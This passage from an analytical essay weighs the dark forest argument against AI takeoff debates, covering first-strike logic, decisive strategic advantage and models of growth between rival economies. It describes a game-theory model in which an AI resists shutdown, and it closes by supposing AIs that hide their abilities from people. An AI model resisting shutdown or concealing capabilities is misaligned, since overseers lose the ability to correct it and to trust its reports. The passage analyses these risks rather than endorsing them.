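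The waiting period addresses the fear of a jump by setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could fit at most about four to six generations into a year. Outside evaluators would also have time to notice a recursion before it had gone far. But foreign governments would have to trust the evaluators' reports, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

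David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means rules that serve the companies they regulate, and large developers could afford tests and inspections that might keep smaller competitors out. Rendall and colleagues are similarly suspicious of the industry's warnings about a race with China, which can help companies argue against regulation. Commercial motives are a good reason to examine either claim closely, but a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still make a dangerous jump less likely.

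American companies might also lose much of their lead if they slowed down and Chinese developers did not, because the proposed wait is nearly as long as the best Chinese open-weight model's three-month lag. The American companies could, however, keep working with human researchers and older models during the wait.

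## Where do the strategic argument and the AI takeoff debate agree, and where do they differ?

Liu's argument and the takeoff debate draw on the same few episodes of rapid change. Liu lists the ages from foraging to the information age. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) reports that Christiano expects the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and notes that some nations already lead clearly in AI. Because the evidence is shared, neither argument independently supports the other, and both are weaker if the Industrial Revolution was slower than people used to think.

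### From "fast" to "too fast to answer"

Both arguments also invite the same mistake, which is easy to miss in an inference like this one:

1. The Industrial Revolution took about 50 years, by Crafts's figures for output.
2. AI will bring a similar change 10 times as fast, in about five years.
3. Therefore no rival will be able to respond in time.

The first two steps compare one change with another, but the conclusion compares a change with a response, and those steps don't establish how long a response takes. Of the response times in the table, the 200 years comes from the speed of light and the others are assumptions.

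| Change | Length | Who has to respond | Time needed | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 50 years | A neighbouring country copying the machines | 20 years | Yes |
| Industrial Revolution | 50 years | A civilisation 100 light-years away | 200 years | No |
| AI takeoff | 5 years | A rival company copying the models | 6 months | Yes |
| AI takeoff | 5 years | A government building a new defence | 8 years | No |

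*Dark Forest Theory* avoids the mistake by defining a technological explosion as growth within far less time than two civilisations need to exchange messages.

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a gradual takeoff would be safe. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

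### Neighbours who can see each other

| | Dark forest | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other parties | An unknown number, mostly hidden | A few known companies and states |
| Contact | Replies take decades or centuries | Developers watch, copy and hire from one another |
| Main fear | A neighbour's leap | A rival's leap, or losing control of one's own AI |
| Time to respond | Centuries | Often weeks or months |
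| Striking first | Destroying a civilisation | Sabotaging a rival, or releasing an unsafe AI before the rival does |
| Warning signs | Light that left its source long ago | Test results, products and large data centres |

AI developers usually know who their rivals are. Dam notes that ten of the sixteen treatments of the strike question assume a known set of players, and accepts that assumption where a civilisation has observed everyone able to act in time. The leading AI powers come much closer to this than Liu's civilisations do. A government considering sabotage therefore has less reason to fear unseen witnesses, and would be harder to excuse if it acted in ignorance. Dam adds that the uncertainty could return on open networks of autonomous agents, where no agent knows who else is present.

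Liu assumes that a civilisation controls its own technology, whereas much of the takeoff debate is about whether people could control AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this problem as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Trusting an AI that fights ends in catastrophe, and shutting down one that would have cooperated loses its benefits. The AI gets nothing if people shut it down, so it has a reason to resist if it expects a shutdown. This resembles a Hobbesian trap, but people can reduce the danger without attacking another country, by testing the AI, limiting its access or not building it.

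Fear of a rival is a reason to hurry, while fear of one's own AI is a reason to slow down. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* even uses "preemption" to mean launching an unfinished, unsafe AI so that the rival cannot deploy one first. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* includes both fears. In its model, a state-backed race to superintelligence ends with one side gaining a decisive strategic advantage, humans losing control of AI, or a war between major powers.

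### The problem of foresight

If nobody can predict a jump, nobody can tell when to prevent it. Suppose a civilisation has a thousand neighbours, each with a 0.1% chance of making a hostile leap over the next two centuries, and nothing distinguishes the dangerous ones. The chance that at least one of them leaps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

That is alarming, but it gives no reason to choose a particular target or date. Because the risks are the same for every neighbour, the civilisation can only adopt a standing policy of attacking all of them or none. The choice depends on whether striking a neighbour is more dangerous than ignoring it. If each strike has a 0.2% chance of provoking fatal retaliation, attacking all thousand brings an 86% chance of destruction, which is worse than leaving them alone. If each strike has a 0.05% chance, attacking them all brings a 39% chance of destruction, which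 is better than leaving them alone. On average, 999 of the thousand neighbours attacked would have been harmless.

The same difficulty arises with AI if the feared jump is an unexpected discovery, because any laboratory might make it. Preventing it by force would require attacking AI research everywhere, the policy Fearon warned of.

A predictable rise does give a rival a moment to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney writes that China would probably have time to respond to an American takeoff lasting months to years. Delaney puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power at 70%, the chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down at 60%. Together these give

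0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The figures are personal guesses, but they show how many things have to go right for such a threat to work, even with enough warning.

Warning also gives the threatened side time for alternatives to sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes three months to arrange and copying the rival's AI takes nine. The threatened side can do neither with less than three months' warning, and with more than nine it can catch up without attacking. Sabotage is the only effective response when the warning is between three and nine months.

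In Liu's forest that interval may not exist. Suppose a civilisation sees the first sign of a technological explosion on a planet 100 light-years away. Its strike would land at least 200 years after the explosion began, so striking works only if the target needs longer than that to become dangerous. The target's own weapons would then need at least another century to arrive. A civilisation that can strike in time therefore has more than 200 years after seeing the sign before it could be hit. If Korhonen is right about how soon humans could settle in space, that is long enough for a civilisation like ours to spread out instead of striking.

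Foresight makes peaceful responses possible but doesn't guarantee that they work. Spreading out might not protect the threatened side forever from an enemy that keeps growing, and bargaining can still fail because of the commitment problem.

### Can a slow takeoff still produce a dominant power?

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of a faster Industrial Revolution and argued that it could still let one AI project take over the world. Since about 1700, military technology has changed so quickly that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo inferred that a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else. None got that far ahead, partly because spies and entrepreneurs carried British inventions abroad. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and one company might be able to keep its discoveries secret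 that long. Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains a serious flaw that Kokotajlo found in the argument a few months later. Suppose a company has 30 secret discoveries in a field that makes ten a year, so it is three years ahead. If AI makes the whole field ten times as productive, rivals can make 30 discoveries in less than four months, and the company would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead. A lead measured in time therefore shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader makes a large share of that progress itself.

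Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the important research when a takeoff began could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major power, though not a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

A whole country could also pull ahead through economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes growth accelerate as an economy gets larger. It uses the equation

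Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. The table applies this to a leader with 60% of world output, with k chosen so that the leader's output would become infinite after 30 years.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 24 | 300 | 86 | 3.5 |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 16 |

Both sides follow smooth curves, and the leader never has to attack anyone or break an international norm. But the calculation assumes that the two sides neither trade with nor copy each other. Forethought considers copying the strongest objection, citing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. To stop this, a leading country would have to block profitable sales as well as spying, which would take a large, coordinated effort. In the LessWrong discussion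 of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so copying would not speed up to match if the leader's progress became a hundred times as fast.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leading and a following economy under thousands of different assumptions. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce lasting dominance but was not necessary, because a leader could also achieve it by learning from wider use of its AI or by reinvesting its profits in more hardware. In other runs, technology spread and the follower caught up.

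In Sytsma's model, the follower's attempts to change the outcome worked much better while the gap was small. The model is about economic competition, but a government could easily draw a military lesson from it. Slow growth gives a follower more time to act, but the best time may come early, when it can't tell whether the lead will last. In that case, the follower has a preventive motive even without a sudden jump.

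### Naudé's alien superintelligence

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) combines the dark forest argument with a fast AI takeoff. If AI on Earth will one day improve itself, pass a threshold and make a "sudden jump" to superintelligence, the same has probably happened elsewhere. Any advanced aliens that humans meet are therefore likely to be superintelligent AIs, perhaps with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. The chain of suspicion and the threat of a technological explosion give them a reason to destroy Earth once they find it.

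The jump matters less here than it seems, because aliens with a long enough head start could be far ahead of humans however slowly they developed. Even at 0.01% growth a year, output doubles about every 7,000 years, or more than 140 times in a million years.

A jump could also matter if the aliens feared that humans were about to make one, but the game Naudé uses to justify a strike does not include the chance of a jump. An alien civilisation that strikes Earth gets a positive payoff for preventing possible hostility later. If it does nothing, it gets zero at best and is destroyed at worst. Striking is always better because Naudé assumes payoffs that make it so. In this game, strikes never fail and no one else sees them, although Naudé warns elsewhere in the paper that an attack could reveal the attacker's position.

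The argument needs to show that striking has a positive expected payoff. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans would otherwise do the aliens 100 units of damage, and the expected loss from striking, including retaliation, is 2 units. Striking then has an expected payoff of 1 − 2 = −1, so the aliens should hold back. If the chance is 5%, the payoff is 5 − 2 = 3, and they should strike. Which case applies could depend on how likely a jump is, but Naudé doesn't estimate this.

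Naudé recommends developing AI faster, keeping the economy growing and studying the Fermi paradox, not an attack on anyone. The argument for faster AI is that humans may need it to detect aliens and defend themselves. But faster development could also increase the risk of losing control of AI, and Naudé acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of aligning it with human values. The timescales favour patience, since Naudé cites an estimate that humans will meet an expanding alien civilisation in about 500 million years, and an extra century spent on safety would use up 0.00002% of that. A hidden civilisation might attack much sooner, but if it is a million years ahead, a few decades of faster AI progress would do little to close the gap. Rapid growth might even attract an attack, and Naudé quotes a warning against looking like "a rapidly expansive civilization".

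Naudé also concedes that the argument may project human habits onto machines. Superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another entirely.

### Other dark forests of AI

*the dark forest of ai cooperation* (2026), a newsletter essay, applies Liu's axioms to the United States and China. It replaces survival with security, and finite matter with chips and rare earth elements. Its version of the chain of suspicion is that a country that shares its AI cannot be sure others will share theirs. Its version of the technological explosion is AI that improves itself. The writer doubts this will happen but thinks other people's belief in it is enough to make countries undermine one another.

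Belief can motivate an attack, but one of the essay's examples shows where the comparison fails. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. If they were right, Moonshot kept up by learning from a rival, which Liu's hidden civilisations cannot do.

Other writers use the idea of hiding but leave out sudden technological jumps. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, Continuations (2025) imagines many superintelligent AIs on Earth, each taking few resources so that the others do not notice and attack it. The forum post *ASI Game Theory* extends this to space, where a hostile AI would have to fear older and stronger ones. *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, a book chapter, starts from the idea that intelligence lies partly in deciding what to keep secret.

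Continuations presents the prospect of AIs keeping one another in check as somewhat reassuring. But an AI that hid from other AIs would probably hide its abilities from people as well. People would then lose the warning that steady progress normally gives, and the AI's progress would look like a jump when it finally used those abilities.
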